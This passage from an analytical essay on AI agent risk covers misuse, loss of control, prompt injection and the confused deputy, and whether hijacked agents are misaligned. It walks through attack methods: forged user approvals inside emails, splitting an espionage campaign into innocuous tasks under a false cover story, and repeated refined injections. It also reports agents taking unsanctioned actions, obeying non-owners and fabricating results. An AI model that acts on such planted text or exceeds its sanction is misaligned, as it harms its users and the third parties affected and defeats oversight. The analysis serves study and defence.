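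Even if the first two steps hold, it doesn't follow that the user alone is at fault. In *Auto-GPT*, the project's developers disclaim liability and tell users that they are solely responsible for what they do with the software. But the developers chose to include a mode that they called potentially dangerous, and OpenAI supplied a model that went along with a plan to destroy humanity. The user may deserve nearly all the blame for ChaosGPT, but other people could have prevented it. How the law would divide liability among them is a separate question.

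### When the user can't stop the agent

The misuse argument is weakest at explaining what happens after release. Once nobody supervises an agent, it chooses its own steps, and the user may eventually be unable to call it back. The misuse has then become a loss of control, meaning that nobody can reliably steer or stop the agent.

Suppose the shop owner starts the fraud on Monday. To reach more customers, the assistant rents a server and sets up more agents there, each with part of the mailing list. On Tuesday the owner loses his nerve and shuts down the assistant on the shop's computer, but the agents on the server keep running, and he has no list of what they are doing. Monday's emails are plainly misuse, but by Wednesday the agents are sending emails against the owner's wishes, and nobody else ever wanted them sent.

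If a user launches an agent to commit fraud and then can't stop it, it is more accurate to call the launch misuse and whatever happens after the user can no longer stop the agent loss of control. The user still seems to be to blame for the harm, as someone who lights a fire is to blame for what it burns even if he tries to put it out. But calling the whole case misuse doesn't explain why the harm continues, and it is little help to anyone trying to end it. Training the model to refuse fraud might have stopped the user at the start, but once the agent is out of the user's control, somebody has to find the server and switch it off.

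ChaosGPT's user could stop it by pressing Ctrl+C, and OpenAI could have cut off its access to the API it depended on. An agent that runs on a downloaded model has no provider that can cut it off. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that agents can carry out unintended or unsanctioned activity, and that the risk grows with their autonomy. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to limit agents' access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down. This advice is meant for honest users, and someone who has released an agent on purpose has not followed it.

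The fraud story is invented, but agents run by careful people have acted against others without permission. In 2026, AISI disclosed that its agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had approved. AISI specialises in testing such systems and wanted to avoid harm, so a criminal who leaves an agent unsupervised is unlikely to control it any better.

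### A user who deceives the agent

In the largest documented case of 2025, the agent lacked the roughly accurate picture of its use that the misuse argument assumes it has. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

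Claude's training would normally lead it to refuse such work, but the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and that Claude was helping with defensive testing. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked routine, and Claude did them without seeing their overall purpose.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical phase, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. People chose the targets and made the important decisions: whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Anthropic called it the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. Anthropic was reporting on the misuse of its own product, and it could see only what passed through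 Claude.

The attackers in the campaign had a harmful goal and got around Claude's safeguards by lying, but they kept supervising it. They had to check its work because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Spies who want particular documents also have more reason to stay in charge than someone who wants chaos. The most determined malicious users may therefore be less inclined than pranksters to let an agent run unsupervised, at least while agents still need checking.

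The deception makes the user's guilt clearer. ChaosGPT's user told it outright that its aim was destruction, whereas Claude's stated task was work that a security firm might legitimately pay for. All the harmful intent in Claude's case was human. Anthropic treats the case as misuse, which seems correct.

But "the agent does as told" can mean that it carries out its tasks or that it serves the goal it was given. Claude carried out the individual tasks, but they served a different goal from the defensive testing it was told about. Siu and colleagues' jailbreak formula doesn't fit this case well, because the prompt states a permitted objective. A check that relied on the prompt would find nothing wrong, even though most people would call this a jailbreak. The harmful objective existed only in the operators' plans and in the software that handed out the tasks.

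Refusal training has the same limitation, since a model can't refuse to serve a purpose it can't detect. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from a sustained pattern of activity that no single request revealed. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the victims. Monitoring across many sessions exposed the campaign after refusals had failed to stop it, but some intrusions had already succeeded. This monitoring also depended on the attackers using a model that Anthropic hosted.

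### From two tweets to a hardened network

ChaosGPT's user could not have done much damage with the agents of 2023. Attacks on real organisations and controlled tests show that attackers can now do a lot of damage with agents.

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attacks that use AI agents. The agency had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers take programs that security professionals wrote for authorised test attacks and connect them to cheap open models or to access sold by illegal resellers. The most common of these programs was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

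According to the NCSC, these agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. They don't exploit new kinds of weakness, and their tools give a typical attacker no new capability. They are noisy, so defenders can spot them fairly easily for now. The agency thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November officials had still not observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The two statements are about different things, but together they suggest that the change in real attacks is recent.

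AISI's test of December 2026 points to much greater capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's earlier networks contained a deliberate way in for models to find, and this one did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

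| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. Some conditions favoured them, since nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the best result in April had been a first success against a small, weakly defended network.

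The NCSC and AISI describe different attackers. The criminals in the NCSC's post mostly repeat known techniques with cheap models. AISI tested two of the strongest available models with their cyber safeguards off, and stresses that the results don't reflect what the public versions do. For now, someone who wants to unleash GPT-6.2 Astra on a company has to get past OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI can close their account.

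Neither obstacle applies to an open model that its user has retrained. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If the lag stays the same, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at breaking into networks would be available to download between March and June 2027.

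## Security failure: agents redirected by content they read

People who want an agent to do harm can use one that someone else runs. The stranger who emailed the shop used an assistant that already had all the access the theft required. Long before language models existed, computer security researchers called a program tricked into misusing its access a confused deputy.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive extra debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics. To let it save them, Hardy and his colleagues gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's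 billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the permission for its home directory, and had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. He found no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when he and his colleagues added the permission.

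They first tried letting the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a customer with no capability for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it.

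The false invoice from the fraudster posing as the printer closely resembles Hardy's story. The fraudster supplies an account number, as the customer supplied a file name, and the assistant uses the owner's authority to pay it. In both cases the program does its normal job, but the wrong person has chosen the target.

The theft of the tax returns matches Hardy's case less well. The customer was entitled to run the compiler and influenced only where its output went, whereas the stranger isn't entitled to instruct the assistant at all, yet supplies a whole new task. The assistant also has to work out who is speaking to it, and it can be wrong. The compiler never had to, because customers' commands and file contents reached it separately.

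Writers on agents therefore use "confused deputy" in two senses. In Hardy's sense, the problem is how a system hands out authority, and the fix is to hand it out differently. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the company Semgrep, uses this sense when it warns that agents will multiply "confusable deputies" and recommends capabilities. In the looser sense, the deputy is confused because somebody has deceived it. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre leans towards this sense when he compares a language model to a component that an attacker manipulates. Narrower permissions would help with both problems, since an assistant that is only summarising mail doesn't need to send any. But an assistant that pays bills needs access to the bank account, so an attacker can still deceive it about where to send the money.

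### From a planted email to a sent reply

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, recorded hijackings from start to finish, including the model's written reasoning. They targeted an email assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could send mail. In each scenario, the user gave the assistant a task that required only reading, such as summarizing pending legal emails. Another language model, which had the assistant's standing instructions, acted as the attacker and tried to write an email that would make the assistant send a reply.

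In one case, the first email was an ordinary business message whose sender claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. The assistant recognised that the claim came from the sender, not from its user, Michelle, and flagged the email as a prompt injection. The attacker received feedback on the failed attempt and tried again. Its successful email included what looked like an older thread, with a forged message from Michelle giving permission.

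When Michelle made her request, the program around the model fetched the email and added it to the conversation as tool output. The model wrote in its reasoning that Michelle had "explicitly stated" her permission. She seemed to have approved a reply, so it was sensible to send one. The model requested the sending tool, and the program ran it.

The assistant's one mistake was to treat a quotation inside somebody else's email as its user's own words, and it then acted reasonably on that mistake. The attack didn't exploit a bug in the mail program, and the email didn't need to include an instruction to ignore the assistant's existing instructions. The test only required the assistant to send an email that Michelle hadn't authorised. An assistant that could also open files or make payments might make the same mistake about a request for tax returns or money. An approval step would have given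 Michelle a chance to stop the reply.

### Measuring hijacking

Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, a leading open-source test of how easily attackers can hijack agents. It gives the agent tools in four simulated settings: office work, travel, the messaging service Slack and banking. Every scenario combines a user task, the legitimate job, with an injection task, the attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the day's meetings while a calendar entry contains an instruction to forward a security code. An agent that completes the injection task counts as hijacked, and the attack success rate is the percentage of scenarios in which this happens.

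CAISI, the US government centre, used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model had been one of the best at resisting hijacking in earlier AgentDojo tests. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with testers from the UK's AISI to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

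The model was the same in both tests, so the increase came entirely from the attackers' effort. A low success rate for well-known attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent would resist an attacker who studies it.

CAISI also added more serious injection tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. Across five injection tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely. Attacks often got the agent to run a malicious script, which can give an attacker control of the user's computer. Attempts to steal large files succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that testers should still take such attacks seriously because one success could do great damage.

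When CAISI tried each of the same five attacks 25 times, the average chance of an attack working at least once was 80%. Repetition can help because a model's response to the same text can vary. If an attack had an independent 10% chance of working on each attempt, it would work at least once in 25 attempts about 93% of the time. Because the average was only 80%, the model must have resisted some attacks almost every time. Repetition helps an attacker most where the model is inconsistent, and a stranger can send 25 emails almost as easily as one.

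### Success rates for newer models

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested four newer models, two from late 2025 (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4). In each of 150 email scenarios, the attacking model made three separate series of attempts, with up to 15 emails in a series. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of the scenarios. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. With emails that had not been refined against the model, the rate was 0.67%. They then sent the best of the refined emails, unchanged, to three other models.

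They also ran two experiments with no attacker. In the first, a user let a colleague direct the assistant on certain matters, and the colleague then asked for something outside those limits. Some assistants had already handled between one and ten proper requests from the colleague, while others had handled none. In the second, a colleague's email contained two requests. The assistant had authority to carry out one, such as creating a ticket, but not the other, such as confirming a commitment to an outside supplier. In some versions, the user had said explicitly that outside messages needed approval.

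| Model | Sent a reply after a refined attack | Carried out a request outside the colleague's limits (no history / with history) | Sent the unauthorised outside message (no explicit rule / with rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 29.9% / 7.0% | 6% / 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.3% | 36.2% / 24.5% | 34% / 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3% | – | 65% / 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 32.2% / 24.2% | – |

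The first column can't be used to rank the models, because the attacker refined its emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other models received those same emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best in both experiments that had no attacker. Experience with the colleague made the agents more selective about which requests they carried out, but they still carried out more than 90% of those within the colleague's limits.

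These rates can't be compared directly with CAISI's because the tasks and attackers differed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian counted any call to the sending tool as a success, which is much easier to achieve than stealing a company's files. Their attacker also had feedback on the target's responses, which a real attacker might lack. But in both sets of tests, models resisted familiar attacks far better than attacks written for them, and the transferred emails show that an attacker can practise on one model and then attack another. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may resist these particular emails better.

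### EchoLeak and the Binance theft

EchoLeak (2025), the crafted email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, closely resembled the theft of the shop's tax returns, but targeted a real product that Microsoft sells to businesses. Copilot draws on the user's mail and files to answer questions, so the email could affect it while it was working on something else. Researchers created EchoLeak to demonstrate a weakness, and no theft of customers' data through it has come to light.

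The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was far more costly, but AI played a smaller part in it. The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (The Korea Times, 2026), a Reuters report on Binance's own investigation. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, adds that the engineer had clicked a malicious advertisement while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance found the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.

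*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, in September, a second engineer who was looking for a new job interviewed with a company that didn't exist. The interviews included a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

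Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, and kept withdrawing other currencies for nearly four hours. In total, they took about $6.3 billion. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of it, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

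The press accounts of Binance's investigation don't describe any planted text that changed the AI tool's task, although Landymore calls the tool "hijacked". The hackers controlled an engineer's computer, so they may have given the tool commands in the engineer's name. In that case, even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have helped. If the tool could also reach machines that the engineer could not, it was a confused deputy in Hardy's original sense, a program with permissions that its apparent user lacked. The accounts don't make clear whether it could.

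Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was that the victim had AI. The other steps were a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". He thinks this is the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. On his account, the $6.3 billion does not measure the cost of prompt injection. The hack was a conventional security failure, since outsiders used employees' access, and the AI tool was one of several things they used it on.

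### A failure of separation or of judgement?

Experts disagree about what flaw lets planted text redirect an agent. One view, which CAISI holds, is that models don't keep instructions separate from data. If that is right, engineers could in principle fix the problem by building a boundary between the two, and they can measure their progress. Some researchers have tried to build this boundary into a model's architecture, as in the ASIDE work. Others train models to give little weight to instructions in tool output, or use classifiers that look for instructions in incoming text.

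People can accept this diagnosis and still doubt that a fix is coming. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes George Chalhoub of University College London, who thinks prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido wants much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow, but expects prompt injection to remain a long-term problem.

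Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reject the diagnosis, at least for agents that work on long tasks with little supervision. They imagine an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. Whether the agent should issue the refund depends on whether the department head really approved it, and a system that kept the agent from relying on anything in the email would also make it ignore genuine approvals. Agents constantly deal with other people's requests, notes and instructions, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian regard prompt injection as a problem of judging what is appropriate in context.

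Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their account on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that the norms of a setting determine whether it is appropriate to pass on information. Each norm specifies five things: the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. For example, a patient's test results can properly go to a specialist with the patient's consent, but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. On their account, an attacker succeeds by supplying false information about one of the factors that would make the action proper if it were true. The forged message from Michelle misstated who had authorised the reply.

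#### The experiments on defences

To test existing defences, they wrote 4,200 pairs of emails, each differing by a single clause. In one pair, a colleague in the contracts department sends a draft agreement. In the first version, she claims that company policy has already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while in the second she only mentions that an automated reply would be fine.

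They tested the emails on Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers that Meta built to detect injections, and measured how often each rated a random email with a claim of authority as more suspicious than a random neutral one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59. The emails contained none of the phrases that such classifiers learn to recognise, which makes the poor scores less damning. But the result does show a limit that better phrase detection can't overcome. Whether a claim of authority is false depends on what the user authorised, which a classifier can't determine from the email alone.

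To test the effect of safety training, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version further trained to resist prompt injection. They gave both models the paired emails and a user request for only a summary, so neither model should have sent anything. They also gave both models about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest and asked the models to flag anything suspicious.

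| Model | Sent a reply to a neutral email | Sent a reply to an email claiming authority | Flagged the contest injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 89.8% |
| SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 54.6% |

The model with the extra safety training sent far more unauthorised replies and flagged far fewer attacks than the original model. Neither model obeyed the contest injections. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have suppressed the model's responses to certain patterns of wording, or prepared it for a simpler setting in which it should never act on outside content. In their test, the assistant was allowed to act if the user had authorised it.

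The false claim raised the original model's rate of sending by about four percentage points and SecAlign's by about three, so the figures don't show that the training made the model more gullible about authority. SecAlign was much more likely to send replies of any kind. The experiment is good evidence that training against planted commands doesn't automatically teach a model to respect the limits of its user's request, and that it can make matters worse. But it covers only one training method on one open model, so it doesn't show that safety training generally backfires.

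#### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that an agent sometimes can't avoid error. Suppose an agent has checked everything it can about a message. The message may be genuine, in which case the agent should act on it, or it may be an attacker's forgery that looks exactly the same to the agent. Because the agent has the same information in both cases, it must act with the same probability, *q*, in both. Its chance of carrying out the attack is then *q* and its chance of wrongly ignoring the genuine message is 1 − *q*, so the two always add up to 1. An agent that acts on only 5% of such messages falls for 5% of the forgeries but ignores 95% of the genuine requests.

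The proof applies only where the two situations are indistinguishable. If the email assistant compared the account number on the printer's invoice with the one it paid last year, or asked the owner, it could usually tell the genuine invoice from the forgery. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish that indistinguishable cases will always exist. They argue separately that such cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision, because attackers can invent endless false contexts and each method of checking covers only some of them. That prediction is plausible, but the "always" in their title depends on it, not on the proof.

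#### What separation would fix

Some of their evidence supports the other side. Their most common successful tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user, as in Michelle's case. A system that reliably tracked where each passage came from would have identified the message as part of a stranger's email. Ye and colleagues found that models identify speakers largely by how the text sounds, which points to the same weakness. Better separation wouldn't prove that Michelle hadn't written the message, but it would stop the model from treating it as her direct instruction.

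Attacks that use only persuasion, with no forged permission, would be stronger evidence for the judgement view. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told their attacker to argue, for instance, that the user would suffer if the assistant didn't reply, and forbade it to invent quotes or claim prior agreement. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-5.2, but the attacker often broke the rules, and some of its successes depended on claims that the user had agreed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore treat this experiment as exploratory.

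The false invoice, though hypothetical, is a clearer case for their view. An assistant that perfectly distinguished instructions from data would still read the wrong account number as data. Separating the two could stop a stranger from giving the assistant a new task, but not the kind of deception that also fools human bookkeepers.

The security label also fits the two kinds of attack differently. When a stranger's email makes the assistant send out tax returns, an outsider has gained influence that nobody meant to allow, which is a security failure by any ordinary definition. When the assistant pays a false invoice, no permission failed, since the owner meant for invoices to influence payments. That case is closer to ordinary fraud in which the assistant is deceived. It counts as a security failure only if the assistant should have had a way to verify the account but lacked one.

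### "Unlikely to ever be fully solved"

OpenAI made a similar comparison on 22 December 2025, when it described a security update to its browser agent. It wrote that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", because the nature of the problem makes it hard to guarantee that no attack will succeed. The company was still optimistic about reducing the risk.

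OpenAI aims to find attacks before criminals do. The automated attacker that produced the resignation letter is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. It can test an injection in a simulator, study the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI reports that the attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies human testers had missed. The company then trains the agent against the successful attacks and looks for weaknesses in the safeguards around it.

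Eriksen thinks this kind of testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. Part of OpenAI's answer is that its own attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, an advantage outsiders lack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's results suggest this advantage is limited. Their emails, refined only against an Anthropic model, worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, even though their attacker never saw that model's reasoning. However, they tested GPT-5.4 in a simple email assistant, without the additional safeguards OpenAI builds into its browser.

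## Misalignment: does a hijacked or unleashed agent count as misaligned?

A simple argument supports OpenAI's choice to list hijacking under "misaligned goals". An agent is aligned when it does what its principals intend, and a hijacked agent does what an outsider intends, so it is misaligned for as long as the hijacking lasts. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) defines a misaligned agent as one that pursues a goal its operator or user did not request and would not endorse. Read literally, this also covers the email assistant while it forwards the tax returns.

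In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's "misaligned goals" a super-category and would split it by the reason the model is trying to do the wrong thing. Most objections to the argument also concern that reason.

### Doing and trying

The premise that alignment means doing what one's principals intend is disputable. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do" (quoted in Boucher 2023, *AI Alignment & “Malicious” Use*). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, start from much the same idea, with designers or users in the place of H. An assistant that sends its owner's tax returns to a thief, believing the owner wants them sent to an accountant, has failed the owner badly but was still trying to do what the owner wanted.

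Many hijacked agents may be in this position. Ye and colleagues argue that models follow planted text because they mistake who is speaking, rather than knowing who is speaking and disobeying. In one experiment, they planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning and gave a justification for a harmful request. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%), so the models don't seem to have weighed the argument. When the researchers reworded the text to keep the argument but no longer sound like the model, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

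But some agents obey people they have little reason to think are their owner. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested whether agents would comply only with their owners or with anybody, and found that they carried out most requests from other people. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a file listing 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. It seems to have been trying to do what the researcher wanted rather than what its owner wanted, which is misalignment with the owner under Christiano's definition.

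Another question is how lasting a fault must be to count as misalignment. The LessWrong post *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"* argues that such exploits are techniques for misuse, not examples of misalignment in the model. Con artists, politicians and salespeople regularly trick people into acting against their values, and the writer would still consider a grandmother who fell for one of them aligned. The post is about users who trick chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to an attack through a stranger's email. The attack doesn't change the model itself, and the assistant may do its job well the next morning.

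One commenter replied that it depends on how much effort the trick takes. If someone would have to drug the grandmother to make her violent, nobody would call her dangerous, but if a mild insult is enough, she is a violent person. Another thought people were the wrong comparison, because attackers can go after software anonymously and try everything. Both replies seem right about agents. They also imply that alignment comes in degrees, and that we can find out how aligned an agent is only by attacking it.

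### Alignment under attack

The question of whether aligned models stay aligned under attack goes back to Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. They distinguished a malicious user, who wants outputs that violate the developer's principles, from a malicious third party, who feeds data to an honest user's system, such as an assistant that reads and writes the user's emails. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced toxic language, whoever was attacking. They also wrote of an attack making a model "become misaligned even once", so they treated misalignment as something an attacker can cause.

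Carlini and colleagues first tried existing methods of attacking text models. The best one got toxic output 84% of the time from GPT-2, which had no alignment training, and 8% of the time from Vicuna, which had some. To check whether the low figure meant that Vicuna was robust, they used brute force to construct cases with a known successful attack. The existing methods failed to find these attacks, so the 8% figure did not prove that Vicuna would hold up against a better attacker. Attacks using specially altered images succeeded easily against models that accept pictures, and the team conjectured that better text attacks would work as well on text-only models.

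Later contests support them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with AISI. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents, running on 22 models, to break their rules. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model engaged in every type of forbidden behaviour. Common tactics included imitating the operator's instructions in ordinary readable text, rather than using the optimised strings that Carlini and colleagues had in mind. More capable models weren't consistently harder to break.

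*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest in which participants made about 271,000 attempts on 13 models, using only planted text. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply, so these rates would probably have been higher under the 2025 rules.

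A usable definition of alignment has to consider how hard the attack was or why the agent gave in. If alignment required withstanding every attack, no person and none of these models would be aligned.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind call a system's behaviour misaligned if its outputs cause harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it has to be present in the system or its training. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe to detect it in the model's activations. Shah and colleagues compare such factors to a person's unconscious biases. They trace intrinsic reasons to two broad sources, faulty training inputs, such as a reward for the wrong thing, and flawed beliefs or goals that arise in some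 other way.

Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. Suppose an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and hasn't mentioned it. The harm depends on a fact the system had no access to, so Shah and colleagues call it a mistake.

The hijacked assistant can fit either description. The stranger's email came from outside, nobody would have lost anything without it, and the assistant didn't know that the sender was a thief. In those respects the case seems like the funeral. But the email could do harm only because training had left the model likely to follow instructions in somebody else's message.

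Coming from training isn't enough to make a habit misaligned, because all the model's habits came from training, including its readiness to tell jokes. The designers must also be people who "would not endorse" the reason for the behavior. Designers want a model that tells jokes and follows its user's instructions, but not one that decides who its user is by how a passage sounds. If Ye and colleagues are right, the stranger exploited that last habit, and their probes showed that it can be detected. The hijacked assistant therefore seems to meet DeepMind's definition, though Shah and colleagues don't discuss the case in these terms.

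It is less clear that the assistant acts "knowingly", the word in their shorter definition, but *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. Researchers tested five fairly small models as customer service agents on 300 queries, some harmless and some containing attacks. In the model they studied most closely, a probe could tell from the early layers, the first stages of processing, whether an attack was present, but interventions in those layers almost never changed whether the model complied. Interventions began to matter at about layer 19 and had the most effect at layer 24. The model thus encoded the presence of an attack well before the layers that determined whether it complied.

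That counts as knowledge only in DeepMind's very broad sense of the word. The attacks also came in the user's messages, and some used stock phrases that a model could recognise without understanding that anything was wrong. An attack in a polite email from a stranger might not leave the same trace.

Another useful test comes from Shah and colleagues, who write that, for a given input, examining the model is enough to assess whether it is misaligned, whereas identifying mistakes and misuse requires looking at the wider circumstances. With only the assistant and the stranger's email, an investigator could establish that the assistant obeys orders from people who aren't its owner. If the assistant had instead paid a convincing false invoice, the investigator would have to ask the printing company whether the invoice was genuine.

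### Four ways to pay a false invoice

The shop owner's assistant can pay a false invoice for several reasons, and in each case it helps to ask what the owner would think of a human clerk who did the same.

Suppose first that the assistant is deceived about a fact. The owner asks it to pay the month's bills, and one of them is a fraudster's invoice, sent in the name of the owner's printing company, with a new account number. A clerk who paid it would still have been working for the owner. The owner might ask why the clerk, or the assistant, hadn't compared the number with last year's. If the assistant had the old number in its list of suppliers and ignored it because training had rewarded quick completion, part of the reason for the loss was intrinsic. If it had no earlier number to compare, the reason was extrinsic.

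An agent's loyalty to its user can even help someone deceive it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks the agent to confirm a meeting, saying an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. A loyal agent should probably confirm if the claim is true, but if it is false, the attack works only on an agent that cares about its user's interests.

In another version, the assistant takes orders from injected text. The owner asks only for a summary of the mail, but one email contains a paragraph telling the assistant to pay the attached invoice. This has no close human equivalent, because clerks who receive letters demanding money don't mistake them for instructions from their employer. A clerk who paid every bill whose sender said "pay this now" would be taking orders from anyone who wrote in. The clerk would not be corrupt, since nobody had offered a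 bribe, but the owner would still have to replace them, because more care with account numbers wouldn't help.

The email might instead contain a forged approval, in which the owner appears to authorise the payment. Fraudsters also trick human staff by impersonating the boss, and a clerk who is fooled this way is still loyal to the boss. Much depends on how convincing the forgery is. The forged note from Michelle arrived inside a stranger's email, which most clerks would at least have queried. If the fraudster had broken into the owner's account and written from there, neither a clerk nor an assistant could have detected the fraud from the message alone.

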